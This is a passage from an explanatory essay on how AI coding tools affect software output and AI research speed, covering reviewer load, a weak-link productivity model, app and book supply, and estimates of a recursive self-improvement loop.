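Checking became the problem because the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, doubling each reviewer's load. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. A larger share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment. The share of changes that the company later had to undo did not rise, which is mildly reassuring, but mistakes in software can take years to surface.

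This site was unusually favorable, so its results are closer to an upper limit than an average. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the long wait and the difficulty with old code. Even so, the company doubled its output in ten months rather than over decades.

### Seventeen times the code

More pull requests do not necessarily mean more software for people to use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work of more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, from the first idea typed into a file to the published release. They matched each programmer who started using an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, who was less likely to be using AI.

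Programmers adopted AI in three waves: tools that complete a line as they type, agents that edit code alongside them, and agents that work alone until they finish a task. The table compares programmers' output using all three with their output before AI.

| Measure of output | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
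| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A seventeenfold increase in code written leads to 30% more finished versions. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a weak-link model, in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as reviewing or deciding what to release. How much the extra code helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. They estimate it at 0.25, which means that code is a poor substitute for human effort.

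A simplified calculation shows how tight this limit is. Let C be the amount of code and H the amount of human checking, both starting at 1 and, for illustration, given equal weight. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is ((C⁻³ + H⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3). If checking stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and no increase in code can raise it by more than 26%.

The limit lasts only as long as people do the checking, and the company that He and colleagues studied was already handing much of it to AI. The GitHub data also leave out most of the private software that businesses write for themselves. Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organization had decided not to buy some software because it could build its own with AI, and such programs may never be released publicly.

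### What reached people's phones and bookshelves

The same economists also studied the apps people choose for themselves outside work, using monthly figures from the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and the software site SourceForge. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply at Apple and Chrome, mildly at Google Play and hardly at all at SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase on any of the four, and a larger share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience.

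The supply of books has also grown. According to research that Demirer and colleagues cite, language models tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality declined.

Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps aren't very good or people need longer to find the good ones. It may also simply be that cheaper software doesn't give people more free time. Of all the findings so far, this one comes closest to the unchanged society of the films, because households still have many of the same apps on their phones even though far more exist.

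Common measures can miss AI's effects at home. App store ratings and downloads don't record an hour spent asking ChatGPT about a leaking tap, and a free answer that saves someone a call to a plumber barely registers in economic statistics. In online experiments, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people how much money they would want in return for giving up chatbots. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the value people placed on chatbots was substantially greater than the revenue companies earned from them.

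### AI doing AI research

Rapid disruption would most likely appear first inside AI companies, as AI does more of the research and speeds it up. There are signs that this has begun. Anthropic's staff merged about eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also compared Claude's decisions about what to do next with those of human researchers. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

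None of these figures measures the speed of research. After Demirer's results, eight times as many lines of code is a particularly weak indicator.

Cunningham, who wrote the AGI draft discussed earlier, and colleagues ask what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. They measure ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. A better model makes researchers more productive, their work makes training more efficient, and more efficient training produces a better model. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether gaining one point on the index leads, through this loop, to at least one more point.

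Rough estimates exist for two of the three links in the loop. Research effort and training efficiency have both tripled each year, so a 1% increase in effort has raised efficiency by about 1%. A 1% increase in efficiency has added about 0.065 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, each one-point gain in the index must therefore raise research effort by at least about 15% (1 ÷ 0.065).

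The remaining link, between a model's score and engineers' productivity, is the least certain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Anthropic offered when it launched its coding agent in February 2025. Studies at that time had not established that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

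Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very probably too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain works out to only about 4% per point. On these numbers, AI is speeding up AI research, but each improvement leads to a smaller one unless companies keep adding people and chips.

That is evidence against the claim that a runaway acceleration had started by September 2026. It is weaker evidence about the next few years, because the 9% is an average over a period when the benefit was growing. The index also need not track usefulness in research, since a model might gain one point and suddenly be able to run experiments alone. Cunningham and colleagues collect sources that disagree about what comes next. In August 2025, a panel of experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth of effective computing power, which counts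 better algorithms as extra chips, would triple by 2029, and a panel of successful forecasters gave 8%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

An acceleration might also be limited to work that a computer can check. AI would then prove many theorems, but households would still handle tasks such as planning a wedding themselves. Politics could interfere too, since local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

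### What four years of data can't test

The argument that fiction understates disruption assumes a machine that can do what Star Trek's android Data does and that its owner can copy. No one has built such a machine. In 2026, programmers' AI agents still need someone to check their work, so payroll records can't show what would happen to an economy where agents didn't need checking.

Under the weak-link formula, infinite code raises output by 26% if people still do the checking. If AI also did the checking, a tenfold increase in both code and checking would raise output tenfold. The same equation that accounts for today's small effects therefore implies very large ones once a machine can do every stage. Anyone who extends the current figures in a straight line is assuming that some stage will always need people.

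Early data also fit several kinds of growth. Suppose AI does 1% of office work unaided, and each year this share either doubles or rises by one percentage point. After two years the shares are 4% and 3%, a difference that surveys of firms could easily miss, but after six years they are 64% and 7%.

This reasoning makes the disruption view a little too hard to disprove, because its supporters could explain away any disappointing result by saying that the machines weren't capable enough yet. The view would be easier to test if they named a result that would change their minds. For example, AI might come to do nearly all of the reviewing and testing at the software company, while customers still received only slightly more software than before. Supporters could then no longer attribute the small increase to human reviewers.
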